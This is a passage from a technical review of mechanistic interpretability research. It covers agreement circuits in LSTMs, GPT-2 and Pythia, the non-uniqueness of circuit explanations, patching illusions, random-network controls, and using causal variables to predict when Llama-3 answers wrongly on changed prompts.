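One of them, unit 1150, becomes active at the subject and stays active until the verb, even when another clause comes in between. Its activity then drops abruptly. Its weights to the two number units' forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, as step 2 requires. When its activity drops after the verb, the number units can store the number of a new subject.

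This explanation describes what each part does and how it acts on the next, whereas ablation produced a list of important units. It is the same kind of dynamical evidence as the eigenvalues near 1 in the sentiment LSTM, except that here another unit switches the memory on and off.

The link from unit 1150 to the number units is the least tested part, supported only by weights and recorded activity. Removing the whole group of syntax units reduced accuracy, clearly for singular subjects with a plural noun (p < 0.001) and marginally for the reverse (p = 0.052). But when 1,300 units, including 1150, were ablated individually, only ablating 776 and 988 had a notable effect. Other units may share 1150's function. A direct test would cut only unit 1150's connections to the number units and check whether their input gates then open at "car".

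Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, found the same two number units by attribution. They represent a subject without number by the midpoint between the vectors for "boy" and "boys", then apply integrated gradients to the logit difference $q$, with this neutral vector as the baseline. By the chain rule, each gradient is a sum over all the paths from the subject $s$ to the output:

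$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial s} = \sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{a \to b} \frac{\partial b}{\partial a}$$

where the product runs over the steps from one gate or unit to the next. Most of the influence lay on a single path, whatever words came in between. An attractor did not weaken the subject's contribution but added an opposite one of its own. If the subject contributes 3 to the logit difference and the attractor −1, the verb is right. If the attractor contributes −4, it is wrong. This fits the observation that the long-range units usually hold the right number even when the network fails.

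None of these studies showed that the number units are sufficient. Lakretz and colleagues only removed units. They did not keep the three units and replace all the rest, a test that would probably fail because something has to detect the subject and its number before the units can store it. They also did not copy the number units' cells from "The boy near the car" into a run on "The boys near the car" to see whether the verb changed, which would be easy to do. Giulianelli and colleagues restored correct answers by changing the whole state rather than just these units.

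### Causal mediation in transformers

In a transformer, attention can carry the subject's number directly to the verb's position. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) looked for the neurons involved in agreement in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. It used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the effect of changing the input passes through one component.

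Let $y$ be the probability of the wrong verb divided by that of the right one. The total effect of replacing "boys" with "boy" is

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{swapped subject}}}{y_{\text{original}}} - 1$$

If the right verb is 32 times as likely as the wrong one in both sentences, the ratio goes from 1/32 to 32 and the total effect is 1,023. The indirect effect of a neuron uses the same formula, but the researchers leave the subject unchanged and replace only that neuron's value with its value from the other sentence. This tests whether the neuron's original value is necessary for the full preference.

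When the verb directly followed the subject, total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000. They were higher when adverbs separated the two and lower when a phrase containing another noun did. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects, although they tend to choose the right verb more often.

Finlayson and colleagues averaged the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects in GPT-2 grew steadily towards the last layer. When even a single adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet showed only the second. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two distinct mechanisms for agreement.

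There may be a simpler explanation. If the patched neurons were at the subject's position, the architecture alone would produce the fall to zero, because nothing computed there in the last layer can reach another position. When the verb comes next, the model predicts it from the subject's position, so neurons in late layers can still affect the prediction. XLNet would also fit this explanation, because it computes its prediction at the position of the missing word. The two patterns could then reflect whether information about number has to move between positions, and much of the remaining computation could be the same.

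The neurons with large effects overlapped more between grammatically similar sentence types, but the comparison used the layer in each model where the match was best. The neurons' separate effects also don't add up to their combined effect. Ten neurons that each double the ratio $y$ have an indirect effect of 1 apiece, which sums to 10, but if their effects multiply, together they produce 1,023. Finlayson and colleagues patched neurons only one at a time and suggested groups as future work. They also tested attention heads but found no consistent pattern, which left open how number information gets from the subject to the verb.

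### A circuit that shrinks during training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) patched groups of neurons and heads and followed them through training. They studied Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers, and ten separately trained copies of the smaller Pythia-410m. They used pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

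Let $G$ be the average log-probability of the verb form that fits the original sentence, minus that of the other form. It is $G_{\text{orig}}$ on the original sentences and $G_{\text{other}}$, normally negative, on their partners. For a set of components $C$, the two measures are

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{C \leftarrow \text{mean}}}{G_{\text{orig}}} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{C \leftarrow \text{other}}}{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{other}}}$$

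Necessity is the share of the preference that disappears when the components take their average values. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when the components take their values from the partner sentence. Sufficiency here corresponds to a restoring test, not to a test that keeps only the circuit. If $G$ is 3.48 on one sentence and −3.48 on the other, a patch that erased all number information would bring $G$ to 0 and score 50%. Only a score above 50% shows that the components can supply the other number.

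The models learned the task within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. At step 512 they still chose singular verbs for every subject. By step 2,000, Pythia-1b got both sentences of a pair right 99.0% of the time, and at the end of training it did so 94.8% of the time. Its internal organisation changed much more than its accuracy. The table shows the number of neurons at the subject's position needed to reach 50% on both measures, and the attention head that mattered most at the verb. The head's score is the lower of its two measures.

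| Training step | Neurons | Leading head (layer.head) | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 15.7 | 49% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 15.7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 13.7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 13.7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 13.7 | 67% |

The neuron counts are estimates between powers of two, so the later changes may mean little, but the early fall is large. In eight of the ten smaller models, the count fell from between 345 and 766 to between 6 and 58. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, after which their counts rose again. The leading head changed in six of the ten models. Studying only the finished model would have missed these changes, and studying the model at step 2,000 would have led to a description of a different circuit for nearly the same behaviour.

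To choose candidate neurons, the researchers used a gradient-based attribution score, activation times gradient in a simplified version of the model, and then tested the candidates by intervention. For the finished Pythia-1b they also added a few neurons by hand and removed those that made the least difference. The resulting circuit has 18 neurons and one head:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns. One has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular ones and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns.
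- Head 13.7 carries the number to the last word before the verb. A single direction in its 256-dimensional output accounts for almost all of its effect.
- Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the verb scores. Three favour the correct form, and five work against it. Removing those five increases the model's preference for the right verb by about 25%.

The plural detectors respond to a singular noun as they do to no noun, which resembles the LSTM's singular default. Finlayson and colleagues, by contrast, found larger margins for plural subjects in GPT-2 and suggested that plural verbs might be its default.

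Averaging out the whole circuit reduced $G$ from 3.48 to 0.76, for a necessity of 78%. Swapping its values moved $G$ to −2.29, for a sufficiency of 83%. The head alone scores 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency, so the 18 neurons add a modest amount. The researchers also left the circuit alone and replaced all other neurons in the same layers and positions with values from sentences of the opposite number. $G$ barely changed, at 3.54, so those other neurons are evidently not needed to carry number. But everything outside these layers and positions kept its original values, so the experiment doesn't show that the circuit could produce agreement alone.

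*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the central test of a language circuit is whether it works across different words and structures or only on one template. Yao and colleagues' circuit does fairly well on this test. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%, and its sufficiency stayed above 80% on new subjects and verbs. Its sufficiency was 85% on sentences like "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where a model that copied the number of the first noun would always choose a singular verb. Pythia-1b chose correctly on average, so it wasn't using that shortcut. When an adverb preceded the verb ("The guard near the doctors often"), the model's preference was just as strong, but the circuit's sufficiency fell to 42%. Other components must contribute in these sentences,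 and Yao and colleagues suspect that the circuit's last eight neurons work only directly after a noun phrase.

The Pythia-1b circuit shows how number information moves through the model, but it is incomplete in two ways. The researchers left out the first feedforward block because removing it damaged the model's predictions in general, and they suspect that this block identifies "keys" as plural. They also don't explain why head 13.7 takes the number from "keys" and not from "cabinet". In the LSTM, unit 1150 may make this selection.

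| Method | What it found | Kind of evidence | What it could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on the LSTM | Number is readable throughout the sentence, in a form that changes after the subject | Decodability | Whether the LSTM uses what the probe reads |
| Changing the LSTM's state through the probes | More correct verbs | An intervention that restores some correct answers | Which units matter, or whether the LSTM normally uses these directions |
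| Attribution to words and constants | Singular is a default, and plural needs evidence from the subject | A division of the output score | What happens if a part is removed |
| Attribution along paths in the LSTM | One main path, with attractors adding an opposite influence | Sensitivity, averaged between a neutral and a real subject | Whether the path alone is enough |
| Ablation of single LSTM units | Units 776 and 988 carry number past another noun | Necessity, with zero as the replacement | Sufficiency, and the role of units that can replace each other |
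| Gates and weights of the LSTM | Unit 1150 can hold the number units' gates in the right position | Dynamical structure, from recorded activity and weights | Whether cutting these connections would cause errors |
| Mediation in GPT-2 | Different layers matter when words separate subject and verb | Necessity of single neurons' original values | How neurons work together, or how number reaches the verb |
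| Circuit in Pythia-1b | 18 neurons and one head carry most of the number signal | Necessity, and sufficiency to install the other number | How the model finds the subject, or whether the circuit works alone |

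## Can different mechanistic explanations pass the same tests?

The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b did fairly well on tests of both necessity and sufficiency, but another set of neurons and heads might do equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. If we know only that two numbers sum to 10, neither is identifiable, and measuring the sum more precisely doesn't help. Learning their difference would determine both. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. For mechanistic explanations, this set can be very large.

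### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations of this network in two ways.

In the first search, a program listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, it then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

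The second search started from an algorithm. XOR can be written as 56 formulas of limited depth using AND, OR and NOT. The researchers took two of these and used the interchange interventions of causal abstraction to look for groups of neurons that could play the role of the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings between steps and neuron groups with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each of the two formulas.

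A second XOR network shows where some of this ambiguity comes from. One of its circuits had 24 labellings. In half of them, a certain neuron in the first layer computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1), and in the other half it computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). Both are possible because the neuron has three levels of activation:

| Inputs | Activation | Threshold near 0 | Threshold near 0.32 |
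|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND | NOR |

A logic gate can output only two values, so the researcher has to merge the neuron's middle level with one of the others, and either choice works. If she described the neuron as counting the zeros in the input, she wouldn't have to choose. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from allowing only yes-or-no variables.

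Other labellings barely differ. For example, two of the 24 differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron. In one, the output is 1 whenever its first input neuron is 0. In the other, the second input neuron must also be 1. These rules disagree only when both neurons are 0, which never happens on the four possible inputs. The count of circuits is also inflated, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. The circuits had to pass only a keep-only test of sufficiency, with no test of necessity or completeness.

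The total therefore exaggerates how many substantially different explanations there are, but the researcher still can't tell which of several algorithms the network uses. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

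Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same weights for far more than four functions, so the number of explanations per behaviour might grow more slowly with size than in these experiments. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

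### Causal abstraction with an unrestricted map

The XOR mappings used groups of whole neurons. Distributed alignment search, described earlier, allows more freedom by rotating the hidden state before it swaps part of it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the researcher may use any invertible function $\phi$ in place of the rotation. To transfer a variable from another input $c$ to the base input $b$, she converts both hidden states to new coordinates, swaps the coordinates $V$ that represent the variable, and converts back:

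$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_c)_V,\ \phi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Sutter and colleagues prove that some $\phi$ then gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered in a list, as texts can.
2. No two inputs give the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, there is some hidden state that produces each possible output.
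4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The earlier addition example shows why the result holds. Transferring the carry from 30 + 47 to 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Each hidden state identifies its input (the second assumption), so $\phi$ can work like a lookup table that recognises both problems. Some hidden state makes the network answer 32 (the third assumption), and the researcher can choose $\phi$ so that converting back produces that state. Because $\phi$ supplies that state, the intervention succeeds even if the network never computes a carry.

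The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly every output in practice.

The researchers also tested whether such a map can be found by training, which the theorem doesn't show. They used Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters and a task that involves identifying indirect objects. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With a complex enough map, interchange accuracy was perfect even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had almost perfect accuracy throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

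The claim that a random network implements an algorithm is easy to reject, because without intervention the algorithm solves the task and the network doesn't. A wrong algorithm is harder to detect when the network does solve the task, which is the case the theorem covers.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and in the largest Pythia model their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables along linear directions, and there is evidence that they store some in other ways. The choice of map can also change the conclusion. In a small network trained to judge whether the objects are equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both, linear maps became much less accurate at the third layer, while non-linear maps did well at every layer. A researcher who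 used only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer represented the variables.

Another reply is to test the map on different inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested the complex map on names that had not appeared in training, and its accuracy was low. This reply seems better because it doesn't assume anything about how networks store information. The choice of new inputs matters, though, since the same kind of map did very well on new sentences with familiar names.

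A researcher could also penalise complex maps, as control tasks and description length penalise complex probes. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and that causal abstraction now has the same problem.

### A patch that works through an unused path

Linear maps can mislead too, even when they involve a single direction. Suppose a network's preference for a plural verb is $s + 2b$, where $s$ is the signal it normally uses, equal to −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. A hidden state in another part of the network has two coordinates, $(a, b)$. The coordinate $a$ also equals −1 or 1 depending on the subject, but it has no effect on later computation. The coordinate $b$ would affect the verb preference if it changed, but it is always 0.

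A researcher now patches this hidden state from a plural sentence into a singular one, along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The states are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and their projections on $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched state is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The preference changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, the value it would have if the subject were plural. Patching either $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't change the preference, because nothing uses $a$, and $b$ is 0 in both sentences. The diagonal patch uses the difference in $a$ to give $b$ a value it never normally has. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls $a$ disconnected and $b$ dormant, and describes the apparent success as an interpretability illusion.

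The same study found a likely case in the layer 8 feedforward block of GPT-2 small. This block lies between the S-inhibition heads and most of the name movers in the indirect-object circuit, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Its 3,072 neurons write to a hidden state with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. The researchers trained one direction in the block's activations, and another in the residual stream after the same layer, to carry the information about which name came first. They then patched along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average.

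| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feedforward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Its trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the feedforward block but left most of it in the residual stream, which suggests that the model uses the residual-stream direction.

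In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so finding such variation in a useful direction just reflects the network's geometry. They also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers is a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right and their own method has reached about 85% on another task. The original study had already argued that several components share this signal, so it matters if one of them can move the logit difference by almost half.

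Their most technical objection is that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. They use a small network equivalent to the verb example, with $a$, $b$ and $s$ as a single hidden state. The direction of $s$ is the right one, but they calculate that removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion.

This calculation depends on the length of the vector. The formula for patching requires a direction of length 1, and what remains of $s$ is shorter. Rescaling it restores the full effect, so $s$ passes, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the diagonal direction now passes too. The output of this network depends on only one direction of the hidden state, so every candidate becomes that direction once its disconnected part is gone. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that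 the test doesn't work in this network, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2, the connected part can have up to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between candidates.

The best evidence is in the table's first row, where replacing the feedforward block's entire output did not move the model towards the other name at all. The trained direction can control the model, but it isn't how the model normally passes on the order of the names. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* acknowledges that the block could be described as containing two signals that always cancel, but calls it implausible that so many blocks would contain such pairs.

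### Many circuits for copying

None of this shows how often different circuits in a language model amount to the same explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D ... A B C" the model should produce "D". They drew tokens from four frequency bands, plus a control set with ordinary frequencies, and searched for a circuit three times with each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

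The circuits looked specialised because their edges differed between bands and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But edges the search found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands also indicated that the model represents rare and common tokens in interchangeable ways.

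Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits. The search method removes the edges that seem to matter least, one after another. If two edges can replace each other, like $h_1$ and $h_3$ in network A, a small difference in the prompts can decide which one the search keeps.

To check that their circuit comparison could detect a difference if one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue to indicate which applied. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison correctly found a difference in those models. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, the researchers also found the same pattern as for copying. Their tests could still miss accuracy advantages of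 around one or two percentage points, and the researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

They also noticed a problem with how researchers usually test circuits. If a search selects three of a head's 100 outgoing edges, many researchers keep the whole head, including all 100 edges. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. It also hid the differences between circuits, because the extra edges made up for what each circuit was missing.

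### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found the opposite problem, that a single circuit can hide several mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then used EAP-IG to search for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows faithfulness on each task.

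| Prompts used in the search | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits barely works on the other's task, so the tasks seem to need different mechanisms. But the mixed circuit is faithful on both tasks. About 98% of its edges appear in at least one of the other two circuits, so it is mostly a combination of them. A researcher who saw only its high scores might mistake it for a single mechanism.

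Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within one task. They wrote versions of the task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each, and tested the circuits on each other's prompts. They counted a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts. The table counts pairs of versions across three models.

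| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The two studies agree where they overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a repeated-sequence task, and on this kind of task every circuit worked on the other versions, so different circuits for copying look like different samples of one mechanism.

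For indirect objects and boxes, the circuits clearly aren't interchangeable, but this doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. Each circuit contains only the 5% of edges that score highest for its own version. A single mechanism could rely more heavily on some edges when the prompt is longer. A circuit from short prompts would then leave those edges out and fail on long prompts, while a circuit from long prompts might work on both. Most failures were one-way, as this explanation predicts.

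The box questions fit this explanation too. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, and transfer weakened steadily with distance. One mechanism whose parts vary in importance could produce this gradual decline, without a separate mechanism for each position. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms. Showing that the mechanisms differ would still require repeating the searches, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, and working out what the parts of each circuit do.

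Comparing the edges of two circuits cannot replace testing them. The median edge overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55), where 1 means identical sets of edges.

### Random networks and dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar weakness. In the paper's demonstration, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 film reviews. Several directions in the model's hidden states correlated with whether the reviews were favourable, and a probe predicted this better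 than chance.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations. It doesn't solve the problem with the probe, whose success may be real, as it was for the probe on the untrained ELMo. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends repeating the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the trained network scores higher than all of 99 randomised ones, the probability of that under the null hypothesis is 1 in 100.

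Different null hypotheses test different things. Randomising a single block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and an early training checkpoint can show whether the result appears before the behaviour does. The complex maps of Sutter and colleagues would fail the simplest test, comparison with a random network, because the random network already scores 100%. But random networks don't help choose among the 85 circuits of the XOR network, because all of them come from a trained network that does the task.

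For that problem, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states three things: the questions $q$ that the explanation should answer and how much each matters (a distribution $\mu$), the set of explanations she will consider, and a measure $D$ of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The quantity she wants to minimise is then

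$$R(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(e),\, q(f))\big]$$

where $e$ is the explanation and $f$ the network. "The circuit for agreement" doesn't specify any of these. "The set of at most 500 edges that best preserves the logit difference on these prompts, with all other edges at their mean values" specifies all three. She should also report how uncertain the estimate is, for instance by repeating the search on new samples of prompts and counting how often each edge appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly suggest keeping only the edges that most searches select.

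If several explanations have the same low value of $R$, the stated questions don't distinguish them, and the researcher needs more questions. For the two XOR labellings that disagree only when both neurons are 0, she could set both neurons to 0 and look at the output. But more experiments won't always single out one of the competing explanations. In network A, the best explanation includes both $h_1$ and $h_3$, either of which is enough.

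### Several explanations for different purposes

Some philosophers of science don't think an explanation has to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion using Newtonian, Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation of a network is acceptable if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling outputs. They interpret Wu and colleagues' defence of distributed alignment search partly in this way. If intervening along a direction reliably changes the model's answer, the direction is useful for control whether or not the model normally uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, though it criticises current methods.

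This view is reasonable as long as the competing explanations agree about whatever the user needs to know. An engineer who wants a smaller network that computes XOR can use any of the 85 circuits, regardless of which one the full network "really" uses. But someone who wants to stop a model from doing something needs to know about every sufficient circuit, because if she removes only one, another may still produce the behaviour.

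## Which evidence predicts how a model behaves on new inputs?

Two explanations can make the same predictions for every input tested so far but different predictions for the next one. Comparing methods by how well they predict behavior on new inputs is therefore fair, because researchers can check the predictions without knowing which explanation is true. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared methods this way in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, where they tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, would answer a question correctly.

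### Five tasks and ten changes

For each of five tasks, researchers took from earlier research an internal variable that the answer depends on. They then changed the prompts in two ways that left the task the same.

| Task | Internal variable | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person mentioned only once | Whether that name comes first or second | Chinese names; a reworded question |
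| Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and below the upper one | Another currency sign; typing errors |
| Name a city's country | The country | Another language; examples from one country only |
| Answer exam questions (MMLU) | The position of the right option | Options called "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; a distracting extra option |
| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded prompt |

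Huang and colleagues picked changes that lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. The mechanism is well understood for the first two tasks but only partly understood for the others. For exam questions, the variable covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out the law or algebra.

Two of the methods, confidence scores and correctness probes, use no information about what causes the answer. A confidence score is the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states, usually at the last token of the prompt.

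The other two methods use the causal variable. Huang and colleagues found this variable with distributed alignment search, using only prompts the model had answered correctly. Counterfactual simulation tests whether the variable still works on a new prompt. Suppose the new prompt, translated into English, is "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the office. Du Fu decided to give a book to". "Li Bai" occurs once and comes first, so the variable's value should be "first".

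1. Run the model on this prompt and store the part of the hidden state that should hold the variable. (In Llama, this is a set of 256 directions at the second "Du Fu", in layers 9 to 12.)
2. Choose a prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "Tom and Anna were working at the school. Tom decided to give a pen to". The answer is "Anna", the second name.
3. Run this prompt with the stored part in place. If it holds "first", the model should now answer "Tom".
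4. Repeat with $k$ different prompts of this kind and compute

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of runs with the expected answer}}{k}$$

If the model gives the expected name in only three of ten runs, the score is 0.3. In that case, the model has probably not computed which Chinese name to give, so its answer to the original prompt is likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues allow the expected value ("first") to come either from the prompt or from the model's own answer, and this choice affects whether the method detects an error. Suppose the model stores "second" by mistake and answers "Du Fu". If the expected value comes from the prompt, step 3 should produce "Tom" but produces "Anna", which exposes the error. If it comes from the model's answer, step 3 should produce "Anna" and does, so the error goes unnoticed. But taking the value from the prompt relies on knowing the right answer,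 which the other methods aren't given. This may help explain the near-perfect scores on this task. For a simple chain such as city → country → answer, the method can use the model's own answer, so the results for cities are more convincing.

Value probing takes less compute. A classifier learns to read the variable's value from the model's internal state, using prompts the model answered correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier gives the most likely value. The state looks normal if the classifier gives "first" 98%, but something has probably gone wrong if it gives "first" 55% and "second" 45%.

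### What happened when the prompts changed

Half the answers in each test set were correct. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the ten changes. The confidence column shows the highest of four variants, which overstates that method's performance because nobody would know in advance which variant to use.

| Change | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
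|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
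| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten prompt changes. On unchanged prompts it had almost no advantage, averaging 0.90 over the five tasks against 0.88 for the probe at the last token. The probe was better on unchanged price questions (0.955 against 0.907), but its score fell to 0.627 with a new currency sign.

Comparing the two probes is the most informative, because they differ only in where they read the hidden state. For exam questions and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last token, so the probes are nearly the same. On the other three tasks, the probe on the causal variable averaged 0.92 on unchanged prompts and 0.81 on changed ones, while the probe at the last token averaged 0.89 and 0.70. The difference between what a probe can decode and what the model uses therefore matters more when the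 inputs change.

Another experiment on cities varied how unusual the prompt's examples were. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%. The score for confidence fell to 0.74, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

Knowing a cause doesn't guarantee a good prediction, though. Some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it answers correctly. Causal methods also lost their advantage where the mechanism was least understood, with counterfactual simulation scoring 0.785 on unchanged exam questions and confidence scoring 0.810.

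These scores would also mean many false alarms in ordinary use, where most answers are right. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model succeeded 96% of the time. In 1,000 such answers, a method that flagged 80% of failures and 20% of successes would flag 32 of the 40 failures and 192 of the 960 successes, so six out of seven flags would be wrong.

### Predicting success from a circuit

Counterfactual simulation needs a hypothesis about the algorithm, but de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did not need one in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 open models the same sums in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

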